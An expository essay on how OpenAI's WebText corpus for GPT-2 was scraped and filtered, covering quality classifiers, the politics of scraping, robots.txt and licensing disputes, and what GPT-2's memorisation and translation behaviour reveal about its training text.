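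People in less prestigious occupations lost more pages to all five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was weak. Some results didn't fit the idea that filters simply reproduce social status. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly all the filters removed more of the organisations' pages. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy. For the quality classifiers, a site's subject generally mattered more than who ran it or where.

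The way a filter measures similarity to its reference text also matters. One of the six filters used Wikipedia as its reference but measured perplexity under a small language model instead of training a classifier. Its average scores for different subjects had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier. Two developers who both choose "text like Wikipedia" could therefore end up with quite different corpora.

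### Does filtering make better models?

The main defence of quality filters is that they help models learn. Raw web text contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and repetition, and a model trained on text with less of these may learn more from the same amount of computing. People who build corpora therefore have good reason to filter, even if "quality" describes their method poorly.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested how strict a GPT-3-style filter should be. He used OpenWebText2 as the reference and varied α, which controls the filter's strictness, from 1 to 8, discarding between 41 and 93 per cent of Common Crawl documents. For each setting, he trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the filtered text. Average accuracy over 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and on almost every test the strictest filter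 didn't produce the best model.

Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A mild filter removes obvious rubbish, but a stricter one increasingly selects for superficial similarity to Reddit-linked pages. To test this, he trained another classifier to recognise text resembling a collection of books. If the original filter selected good writing in general, book-like text should have become more common as the filter became stricter. Instead, its share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60 per cent of documents, then fell sharply. Abstracts of medical papers showed a similar pattern.

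Several tests in Gao's experiment showed no clear trend, and the error bars covered variation between test questions but not between training runs. Gao also tested only one type of classifier.

Later results suggest that the choice of reference text matters more than strictness. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a competition, *DataComp-LM*, in which every team trains models the same way and changes only the training text. Their own entry kept 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6 per cent, nearly as strict as OpenAI's selection for GPT-3. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this text scored 64 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent after training with 6.6 times as much computing.

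*DataComp-LM* (2024) reported 416 experiments with different training sets and model sizes, and concluded that filtering with a trained model was the key step. Changing the details of the filter moved a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35 to 44 per cent. The best filter was a simple classifier that used words and pairs of words, much like a copy of GPT-3's filter. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's examples of good text were mostly conversations with GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. The filtering method had barely changed since 2020, but the examples had changed from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit to a chatbot's answers.

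Li, Fang and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality had limited value for choosing training text. So the pages that improve a model's test scores may not be the ones a careful reader would call good.

### What newer filters select

Wettig and colleagues compared the DataComp-LM filter with the one behind FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's developers used a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the educational value of web pages, and then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and serve as the filter. Wettig and colleagues used each filter to select the best-scoring 29 billion tokens from 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which they had already cleaned with simple rules. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

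| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| DataComp-LM filter | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 14.0 |

Both filters raised the average, which supports the case for filtering. But the FineWeb-Edu filter slightly lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a description. Both filters also made the models worse at predicting held-out text (their perplexities were higher). If "quality" meant helping a model predict the next token of ordinary web pages, the random selection would be the best of the three.

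To find out what the filters had selected, the team used a language model to define categories of web pages and trained smaller classifiers to sort the text into 24 topics and 24 formats. Some of the shares changed a great deal:

| Share of the text | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DataComp-LM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
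| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games (topic) | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

News was prominent in WebText, and classifiers trained on Reddit-linked pages gave it high scores, but both newer filters reduced its share. They differed in their treatment of entertainment, games and readers' comments. The FineWeb-Edu filter raises the share of formal, explanatory text, which may partly explain why Deas and colleagues found less African American Language in FineWeb-Edu than in any of the other 11 corpora they searched.

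Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from changing the mix of subjects. Wettig and colleagues copied its mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category. This gave 84 per cent of the filter's improvement in average score, so using the filter to choose pages within a category added fairly little. The same procedure gave only 35 per cent of the DataComp-LM filter's improvement, so that filter must also select for differences between pages of the same kind.

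The best mix of subjects in the training text depends on the test used to judge the model. Researchers trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each test. The predicted mixture for MMLU raised science and technology from 4.1 to 26.3 per cent of the text. The one for HellaSwag cut it to 2.3 per cent and raised pages about homes and hobbies from 5.9 to 16.5 per cent. A physics page therefore counts as good text for MMLU but poor text for HellaSwag. These predictions come from small models and may not hold for large ones. However, when the researchers used a mixture designed for both tests to guide the FineWeb-Edu filter, the average score rose from 54.2 to 56.2 per cent, and the filter's loss on HellaSwag became a gain of 5 points.

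Developers still use the older approach of treating uncurated web text as examples of bad text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts text into high and low quality for an Arabic language model. The model's developers counted raw Common Crawl text as low quality because nobody had curated it. A well-written Arabic article in the raw crawl would therefore have been used as an example of bad text.

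## In what sense a scraper has politics

Hua and Raley wrote that the scraper behind WebText might have "its own politics", but they didn't say what they meant by the word. When people call training text political, they may be talking about any of these:

| Sense | Question | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan lean | Does the text favour a party or an ideology? | Clues point both ways |
| Representation | Whose writing is in the corpus, and how much of it? | Much news, few small businesses |
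| Authority | Who decides what goes in, and who can refuse? | OpenAI decided |

The clues about WebText's partisan lean come from Reddit and don't measure the lean of the text itself. Nearly half of the Americans who got news on Reddit in 2016 called themselves liberal, but at least 40,000 of WebText's pages had appeared on a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

A corpus can do well in one sense and badly in another. A corpus with equal amounts of text from left-wing and right-wing newspapers would have no partisan lean, but journalists would have written all of it. A collection of private messages could match the population exactly in age, sex and region even if a company had taken every message without permission. A corpus of licensed newspaper archives would have every publisher's consent but hardly any writing by plumbers or teenagers.

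The case for calling a scraper political doesn't depend on partisan lean. It is mainly about representation, and it has four premises:

1. The scraper's settings help decide whose writing enters the corpus, and in what proportion.
2. The developers could have chosen other settings.
3. The proportions affect how people are treated.
4. An arrangement that settles such matters among people with differing interests is political.

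If all four premises are true, the choice of settings is political. The settings are everything the developers fix in advance, such as the list of sources, the karma threshold, the blocklist and the text extractor. Calling the choice political doesn't imply that it is unfair or that the developers noticed it was political. The first three premises are factual claims, and the fourth depends on what "political" means.

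### Low bridges and tomato harvesters

The fourth premise comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within them. By this definition, a road or a machine can be part of politics without any connection to a party or government.

Winner's best-known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, the official who built them, supposedly made them too low for buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have had trouble reaching the beaches, while white car owners could still drive there. If so, Moses built a social policy into the bridges, and it kept working without anyone having to enforce it.

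The story is probably wrong. The sociologist Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for him and one with a planner who had measured a bridge decades after Moses built it and found it only 11 feet high at the kerb. But American parkways generally barred buses and lorries whatever the height of their bridges, so higher bridges would have cost a lot without letting more buses through. Long Island also had a railway and many ordinary roads.

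Joerges didn't clear Moses of prejudice. Moses had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges thought Moses supported policies that left racial inequality in place. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges said he hadn't set out to disprove Winner's account. Other philosophers have accepted the correction but kept the general idea. According to *The Public Thing*, the story still illustrates that artefacts can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to the bridges and extend the analysis to social media algorithms.

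The mistake about the bridges is easy to repeat with a scraper, though, because a rule that looks exclusionary has no effect if something else already keeps the same people out. OpenWebText's minimum length of 128 tokens, for example, made no difference to a short village newsletter that nobody had ever posted on Reddit. To show that a rule matters, a researcher has to compare the results with and without it. Google's C4 corpus exists both with and without its obscenity blocklist, and comparing the two versions shows that the list removed pages labelled as African American Language far more often than pages in general.

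The bridges are also a poor model for WebText because the story depends on Moses's intentions. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it wanted to keep any group's writing out, apart from whatever its blocklist of subreddits was meant to exclude. Winner's example of the tomato harvester fits better. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and made economic sense only on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted against small farmers, but he argued that the research had favoured large growers from the start.

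WebText fits that pattern fairly well. OpenAI wanted readable text on many subjects and used Reddit's votes as a convenient sign of it. As a result, people who already wrote for widely shared websites supplied much of the text, without anyone having to prefer them.

Winner also argued that some technologies require or strongly favour a particular kind of authority. The leading example was nuclear power, which seems to need tight central control. Scraping isn't one of these technologies, since Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built a corpus the size of WebText with their own code and published it. Training the largest models on such text takes far more money, but because of computing costs rather than scraping.

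### The comparison with search engines

A scraper is more like a search engine than a bridge, since scrapers and search engines both collect pages automatically and apply rules that favour some over others. In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, "in some cases by design and in some, accidentally", and give others prominence. They regarded this as a political issue as well as a technical one, because it would narrow what the web could do for people. *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective, credits the article with introducing scholars to the subject and connects it with later debates about regulation and the diversity of information online.

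The comparison with search engines supports premise 4 because it shows how a sorting rule can distribute something people want, in this case an audience. But search engines differ from WebText in two ways. A shop owner can check whether a search engine lists the shop, and a customer can try a different engine. A website owner can't check WebText in the same way, because OpenAI never released the corpus.

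The other difference is that nearly everyone who publishes a website wants search engines to find it, while being in a training corpus has both benefits and drawbacks. A minority-language newspaper may want future models to handle its language well. A novelist may object to a model learning from a novel, and a forum user may not want a model to reproduce an old post about an illness. People who are underrepresented in a corpus therefore haven't always been wronged, so an argument about representation needs a premise, here premise 3, that states what the missing people have lost.

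### Did the code choose the pages?

Someone might reject premise 1 by arguing that the scraper only carried out other people's choices. Writers decided what to put on the web, Reddit's users decided what to post, and voters decided what deserved 3 karma. On this view, any skew in WebText comes from their choices.

Suppose a link has 2 karma. It would enter the corpus if one more person voted for it or if OpenAI lowered the threshold to 2. The votes and the threshold are both causes, and neither affects the corpus without the other. Joerges attributes a similar idea to the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a thing's power depends on its connections to other things. So the objection is right that the code didn't determine the selection alone, but premise 1 is only that the settings help to determine it.

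The objection does affect who is responsible for what. OpenAI is responsible for treating upvotes as a sign of quality, which Reddit's users never said they were, but not for a particular user's decision to upvote an article from an unreliable site.

### Was another choice possible?

A developer can object to premise 2 by pointing out that nobody can train on the whole web. Every corpus leaves something out, and it seems unfair to criticise a team for what it could not avoid.

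But someone who has to choose a method can still choose among several. EleutherAI added up the karma from all posts of a link instead of requiring at least 3 on a single post. Google built C4 from Common Crawl without using votes. OpenAI could have tried either method in 2018, or kept WebText's method and added a collection of forum threads to make up for those the extractor cut short.

The objection is stronger against particular gaps. If a page had disappeared before the download, OpenAI could have recovered it only from an archive, whatever the karma threshold. Language detectors in 2018 also made mistakes that OpenAI couldn't have corrected easily. Premise 2 therefore holds for only some settings, and a critic should say which alternative was available and roughly what it would have required.

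### Do the proportions affect people?

Premise 3 needs the most evidence. A corpus can lead to people being treated differently only through what a model later does, such as misinterpreting a dialect, repeating a slur or giving slanted answers to political questions. Researchers have found that training on partisan or state-controlled text can change a model's answers, but an effect in an experiment does not show that anyone was harmed, and GPT-2 was used for few decisions that mattered to people's lives.

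A group's share of the corpus is also a poor guide to how a model will treat it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages about a small religious community, and hostile outsiders wrote 900 of them. Duplicating every page would double the amount of text about the community, but 90% of it would still be by hostile outsiders. Adding 900 pages by the community's members instead would reduce that proportion to just under half. A count of mentions combines what a group writes about itself with what others write about it, though the two can push a model in opposite directions.

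A scraper's setting can matter more for later models than for the first model trained with it. OpenAI used the original WebText as a reference for choosing Common Crawl pages for GPT-3, so choices that Reddit's users made by 2017 influenced what a much larger model learned from.

### Does this make everything political?

People have different interests in almost any piece of software. If premise 4 covers them all, "political" tells us nothing about scrapers in particular.

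In their article, Hua and Raley discuss a setting in one of GPT-2's sample-generating scripts that controls how many texts to print. According to the documentation, the script continues indefinitely if the setting is 0. They suggest that this line "opens up philosophical and political questions of control". The line may be a good prompt for thinking about machines that run unattended, but the setting isn't political by the four premises, because the person who runs the script can stop it from the keyboard and the setting doesn't divide anything among people who want different things.

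The number of spaces a text extractor puts between two paragraphs isn't political, as far as anyone can tell. C4's blocklist is, because it affected some people's writing much more than others', and its makers could have left it out. Other settings fall in between. A setting is more political if it affects more people, if its effects are larger, if the people affected disagree about it, and if they have little chance to change or avoid it. By this standard a lot of software is still political, but critics have a reason to study blocklists before paragraph spacing.

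### Should a model describe language as it is?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case against very large web corpora in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it combines forms of language without understanding them. They argued that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse, because access to the internet, the way crawlers find discussions, and the later filtering all narrow the range of people represented in it. At every stage, they wrote, the people most likely to hold the dominant point of view are also the most likely to remain in the data.

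"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population. WebText's toxicity scores can't confirm this, because they measure rude language rather than opinions and come without a comparable figure for the population. Studies of filters and blocklists better support the narrower claim that selecting text can add to a skew.

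"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends budgeting for choosing and documenting text at the start of a project, and collecting no more than the team can document. It calls the alternative "documentation debt", and WebText is a good example.

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, endorsed most of the paper but objected to its politics. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Goldberg argued that the paper took for granted the contested view that a good model should reflect the world as its makers think it should be. Goldberg considered it at least as legitimate to aim for a model that reflects how people actually use language. A model trained on text without slurs couldn't recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians who use models to study old texts need the models to reflect the prejudices of the time, and novelists write offensive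 dialogue. If an application shouldn't produce such language, its developers can deal with that in the application.

This is a serious objection to cleaning a corpus until it contains only approved language, but a weaker one to the claim that selecting a corpus is political. Goldberg writes that a model should reflect language as people use it "in a training corpus", which leaves open what the corpus should contain. Readers raised this point in replies to the essay. One, drawing on a comment by Bender, replied that web text isn't a natural sample of how people use language, and that a model might use offensive language more often than its corpus does.

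It isn't even clear what a natural sample would be. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, ten of whom are journalists. Each journalist writes 200 articles a year of 800 words each, and 100 people read each article. The other 990 people each send 1,000 private messages a year of ten words each, and one person reads each message. The journalists' share of the town's language depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Journalists' share |
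|---|---|
| People | 1% |
| Words written | 14% |
| Words read | 94% |
| Words on public web pages | 100% |

Each row describes the town's language "as it is". A developer who wants a neutral model still has to choose a row, and most web corpora start from something like the last one because public pages are the easiest to collect. Reddit's votes then shift the mixture towards what attracts readers.

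Goldberg and Bender's team disagree less than they appear to. A day after publishing the essay, Goldberg added that one could also read the paper as a list of risks for developers to consider, and that most of the disagreement would then disappear. Another reader insisted that the paper had never proposed the fixes Goldberg attacked. Goldberg also called the question of who decides which language to avoid "a huge political issue on its own". Both sides therefore accept that someone is making a political choice, but they differ over whether to make it in the corpus or later, and over what a fair result would look like.

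### Who had authority over WebText

Joerges ended his article on Moses's bridges by arguing that the power of built things comes from authorisation, the rules about who owns a thing, who may use it and who may keep others out, rather than from their form. On the parkways, for example, a rule kept buses out, though people thought the bridges had done so.

No one can tell from a scraper's code how the text it collects will be used. A student and a large company can run identical code on the same pages, and the company may turn the text into a product with millions of users while the student's copy stays on a hard drive.

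The GPT-2 paper ends by thanking "everyone who wrote the text, shared the links, and upvoted the content". Radford and colleagues added that many millions of people had been involved in creating the data. The acknowledgement is generous and accurate, but the paper does not mention OpenAI asking any of these people for permission. Asking would have meant something different for the people who wrote the text, those who shared the links, and those who upvoted the content.

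The writers have the clearest claim, because the model learned from their words. Many of them had never used Reddit, and their pages entered the corpus because somebody else linked to them. The people who shared the links chose the pages but usually owned nothing on them. The voters were judging whether a post should move up or down on a website. OpenAI used those votes to select training text, which few voters could have foreseen in 2012 or even 2017.

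There was a practical reason not to tell Reddit's users in advance how their votes would be used. Anybody with three accounts could have put a page into WebText by posting a link to it and upvoting the link twice. If users had known this, advertisers and political campaigners would have had a reason to try it, and the votes would have become a worse sign of what people liked. That doesn't explain why OpenAI gave writers no way to withdraw their pages, or why it didn't publish the corpus or the full rules afterwards.

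#### Scraping from below

In *Scrapism*, the artist and programmer Lavigne (2023) argues that this kind of authority on today's web depends on who has the most direct access to companies' databases. Web pages are written in an open format that any program can read, and the web has needed crawlers from early on because it has no central index. The first, the Wanderer, dates from 1993. Companies copy open pages into their own databases and treat the result as private property. Ordinary users supply much of the data but can see only the small parts that a website's interface shows them.

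WebText fits this description closely. OpenAI built it from pages that anyone could open, and then kept the collection to itself.

Lavigne doesn't conclude that scraping is bad, since people can also use it to take information back, which Lavigne calls "scrapism". The programmer Aaron Swartz used a laptop hidden in a cupboard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to download nearly 5 million academic articles, about 80 per cent of the JSTOR archive. Swartz faced up to 35 years in prison and died by suicide before trial. Lavigne suspects that the authorities were so harsh because Swartz's motives were political rather than financial.

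OpenWebText looks like a modest case of scrapism, since its makers rebuilt a company's private corpus and gave it away, though like OpenAI they didn't ask the writers. A journalist who objects to OpenAI copying an article may object just as much to two students doing so, and more if the copy is then free for every other company to use. Lavigne's distinction between closing information off and opening it up is useful for judging what happens to a corpus once it exists, but it doesn't settle whether the writers should have had a say.

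### What robots.txt can and can't do

For most of the web's history, the main way to refuse a crawler has been robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away from the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks every other crawler to avoid only the "drafts" folder. A cooperative crawler reads the file before fetching anything else and obeys the group of lines that applies to it.

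A robots.txt file cannot stop a scraper. The 1994 convention was a courtesy between website owners and people who ran crawlers, and under the formal standard the rules are not a form of access control. A program that ignores the file still gets the page. To enforce a refusal, a site needs something else, such as a password, a paywall or a service that detects and blocks automated visitors.

Even a crawler that obeys can leave the owner with less control than the file seems to offer:

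- It names crawlers and not uses. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data needs the company to run a separate crawler for each purpose.
- An owner has to know a crawler's name to single it out. OpenAI announced GPTBot more than four years after GPT-2.
- It applies only to future visits. Copies that already exist, in a company's corpus or a public archive, stay where they are.
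- It belongs to the site's owner. A freelance journalist or a person who posts on a forum can't edit it.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the WebText scraper read these files. The scraper worked from a list of links, and some programmers don't consider a program that fetches listed pages a crawler. Even if the scraper did read them, a site owner before 2018 would have had little reason to write a rule about language models.

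Restrictions on web scraping grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had come to fully restrict roughly 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4.

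The gap between 5 and 45 per cent shows that a site may forbid scraping in its terms of service but permit it in the file that crawlers read. Terms of service are written for lawyers, and a crawler can't reliably interpret them. The percentages describe what site owners had asked for by 2024. They don't show that text had left any corpus, because C4 dates from 2019 and people can still download it.

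### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit supplied the links and votes for WebText without payment. In 2023 it announced that it would charge for large-scale access to its data. In the documents for its stock market listing in early 2024, the company reported data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. One was with Google, and Reuters reported its value as about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed an agreement that May, and in mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow most crawlers.

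These contracts give Reddit a say alongside the AI company. The people who wrote the posts and cast the votes aren't parties to them, and neither are the outside websites whose pages made up WebText. A licence from Reddit covers only what is on Reddit, so it wouldn't cover the text OpenAI's scraper took from those websites.

In June 2025 Reddit also sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed this. Reddit sued over matters such as breach of its user agreement rather than copyright, because users keep the copyright in what they write. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that supply scraped data. According to that complaint, Reddit had planted a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and its contents appeared in Perplexity's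 answers within hours. If the allegation is right, a site that admits only one crawler can still lose control of its text through that crawler.

#### The New York Times and WebText

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its complaint notes that the newspaper's website ranks fifth among the top domains in the WebText corpus, with 333,160 entries.

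That number comes from OpenAI's list of domains, which seems to count links rather than finished documents, so it probably overstates how many *Times* articles GPT-2 learned from. OpenWebText has about 88,000 documents from the same site. The *Times* would make up about 4 per cent of WebText's 8 million documents on the higher figure and about 1 per cent on the lower. Even at 1 per cent, the newspaper would be one of the corpus's largest sources. In April 2025 a federal judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead.

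Another American case treated the gathering of text separately from the training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that the exception didn't cover the pirated books it had downloaded and kept as a library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The same books could therefore be lawful training material or not, depending on how the company had obtained them. This distinction is similar to Hua and Raley's idea that the code that collects the text deserves its own attention.

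The ruling came from a trial court and concerned books, so it doesn't settle the legal position of web scrapers. Pages that anyone can open raise different questions from pirated copies, and American fair use law doesn't bind courts in other countries.

#### Common Crawl

A public archive makes refusal even harder. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, but its archives hold pages collected years before most publishers thought of blocking it, and any developer can download them. Several publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles, but *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that articles from such publishers were still in the archive, including some normally behind paywalls. Common Crawl denied that its crawler gets around paywalls.

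Deleting the pages from the archive would give the publishers more control. It would also damage a resource that researchers use to study the history of the web, and that small developers rely on because they can't pay for licences. Companies that had already copied the archive would keep their copies.

### What refusals do to the rest

Giving publishers more authority can make representation worse. The publishers most likely to refuse have valuable text, staff who follow the subject and lawyers to write the rules. In Longpre's figures, restrictions are far more common among the important, actively maintained sources than in C4 as a whole. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the most accurate news outlets were about 15 times as likely to block GPTBot as the least accurate.

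Public corpora that respect these refusals may therefore have lost some good reporting. Companies with enough money can license the missing articles, so the loss falls mainly on academic and non-profit developers. The newspapers are entitled to refuse, and it would be odd to blame them. A developer who honours every refusal and trains on what remains is still choosing a mixture of text, and could adjust it by giving less weight to unreliable sites or by paying for better text.

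Most site owners have expressed no preference. Suppose that out of 100 sites, 10 refuse, 5 agree and 85 have owners who have never heard of robots.txt. If silence counts as permission, the developer may use 90 sites. If the developer needs a clear yes, only 5 remain, and their owners are probably unusual. The rule about silence therefore determines whether 85 sites can be used, many more than the 15 whose owners made a choice.

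## What GPT-2's behaviour reveals about its training text

OpenAI never published WebText, the text GPT-2 learned from, but anyone can run GPT-2 and look for traces of that text. A trace is a feature of a model's behaviour that is best explained by something in its corpus. If GPT-2 writes out a long random code that appears on only one web page, that page was almost certainly in WebText. GPT-2's grammatical English shows that WebText contained English, but this reveals little about WebText in particular because most corpora do too.

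A trace of the training text in GPT-2's output usually doesn't show which step of the pipeline caused it. It also can't show how GPT-2 would have behaved if trained on different text, because OpenAI released no comparison model trained on another corpus. The lack of a trace is weak evidence that a text was missing from the training data, since a model can be trained on a text many times without learning it well enough to repeat it.

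### Text that GPT-2 memorised

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 write a large number of texts and used statistical tests to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised. OpenAI then searched WebText and found 604 of them. The search accepted close matches, so a few of the 604 may be wrong. The team sorted them by hand, putting some in more than one group. These are some of the groups:

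| Kind of text | Examples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Names of individuals outside the news | 46 |
| Random-looking codes | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Computer code | 31 |
| Configuration files | 30 |
| Religious texts | 25 |

News comes first in the table, as expected, because WebText contains so much of it. But the table doesn't show WebText's overall mix, because the team was looking for memorised text, and models memorise repeated text more easily. Licences, for example, are a small part of the web, but people copy them widely.

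The log files and configuration files are more informative because they show that OpenAI's extraction and cleaning let through text that nobody wrote for readers. One likely source is Pastebin, a site where people store plain text, which Carlini and colleagues describe as the 12th most popular domain in GPT-2's training set.

Some of the memorised strings each appeared in only one document. One was a random identifier with about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so GPT-2 can't have produced it by luck. Another was 87 characters long and occurred ten times in its document.

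A page on Pastebin let the team study repetition more closely, because it listed links to discussions on the Reddit forum r/The_Donald and repeated some many more times than others. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, but none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The medium-sized model reproduced about half of the links that the largest one did, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help. All three had trained on the same page, so the smallest model's failure doesn't mean the links were missing from WebText.

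OpenAI told the team that GPT-2 had been trained on the whole corpus about 12 times, so a link that occurred 33 times in the corpus appeared roughly 400 times during training. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, but evidently not repetition within a document. This is one of the few traces that point to a particular step in the pipeline.

Half of the 32 examples with contact details concerned private individuals. The information was public when the scraper collected it, but GPT-2 could also reproduce some content that had since disappeared from the web pages.

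Some false statements in GPT-2's output do not come from false statements in WebText. In one sample, the model described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. It had combined two events from different sources.

#### How much did it memorise?

The 604 samples had 256 tokens each. Even if every token came from WebText, they would total only about 0.6 megabytes, or 0.0015 per cent of the corpus. GPT-2 must have memorised more than this, because the team checked only 1,800 samples and what the model can recall depends heavily on the prompt. Given "3.14159", it continued with 25 correct digits of pi, but given "pi is 3.14159", it continued with 799 correct digits.

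Later researchers reported much higher figures for other models. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, reports that GPT-J, a later open model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) suggests that such gaps may arise because prompting a model with its own training text draws out far more than ordinary prompts do, or because earlier studies produced plenty of memorised text but couldn't confirm it. Outsiders studying GPT-2 couldn't confirm memorised text themselves, since they needed OpenAI to search the corpus for them.

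#### Searching an open corpus

When a training corpus is open, anyone can search it this way. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool for its Olmo models. Within seconds, it finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the matching documents.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been left out of its training text. The tool also misses facts that the model learned from a document but expressed in other words. For GPT-2, the nearest substitute is a search of OpenWebText, which is only a rough copy of WebText.

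### The French that got past the filter

OpenAI removed non-English pages from WebText, so Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate a little French. They prompted it with pairs of English and French sentences, each pair joined by an equals sign, then a new sentence and another equals sign. They took the next sentence it wrote as the translation.

They measured the results with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one:

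BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human translation, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The factor b lowers the score of translations that are too short and is otherwise 1.

Suppose the human translation is "The minister denied the report on Monday" and the machine translation is "The minister rejected the report on Monday". The four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU score of 49. One reasonable synonym has lowered the score from 100 to 49. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where a single word choice matters less.

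GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. It scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French, slightly lower than the score from replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary.

Radford and colleagues ran a language detector on WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French. That is one part in 4,000 of the corpus, and about 500 times less than earlier researchers had typically used to train translation systems without translated examples. The filter had therefore let some French through, but left GPT-2 very little to learn from.

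The difference between the two directions fits this explanation. GPT-2 had to recognise some French words to translate into English and could then rely on its good English, but translating into French meant writing a language that had barely appeared in its training text.

GPT-2's translation scores can't show how much of its ability came from the 10 megabytes of French detected in its training text. French and English share many words and names, so a model can get some matches by copying the source text. The detector may also have missed short French quotations inside English pages, which are the most useful examples if a translation follows. Someone would have to retrain GPT-2 without any French to separate these causes.

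### What "TL;DR:" does

"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read". People on the web write it before a short summary of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, let GPT-2 continue for 100 tokens and took its first three sentences as a summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and sequences of words a summary shares with a reference summary:

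| Summary | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best system at the time | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries scored 6.4 points lower without the hint "TL;DR:". Nobody had trained GPT-2 to summarise, so it had probably learned what usually follows "TL;DR:" from pages that use it. The abbreviation is common on Reddit, but WebText left out Reddit's own discussions, so the examples presumably came from other forums and blogs, or from pages that copied Reddit posts.

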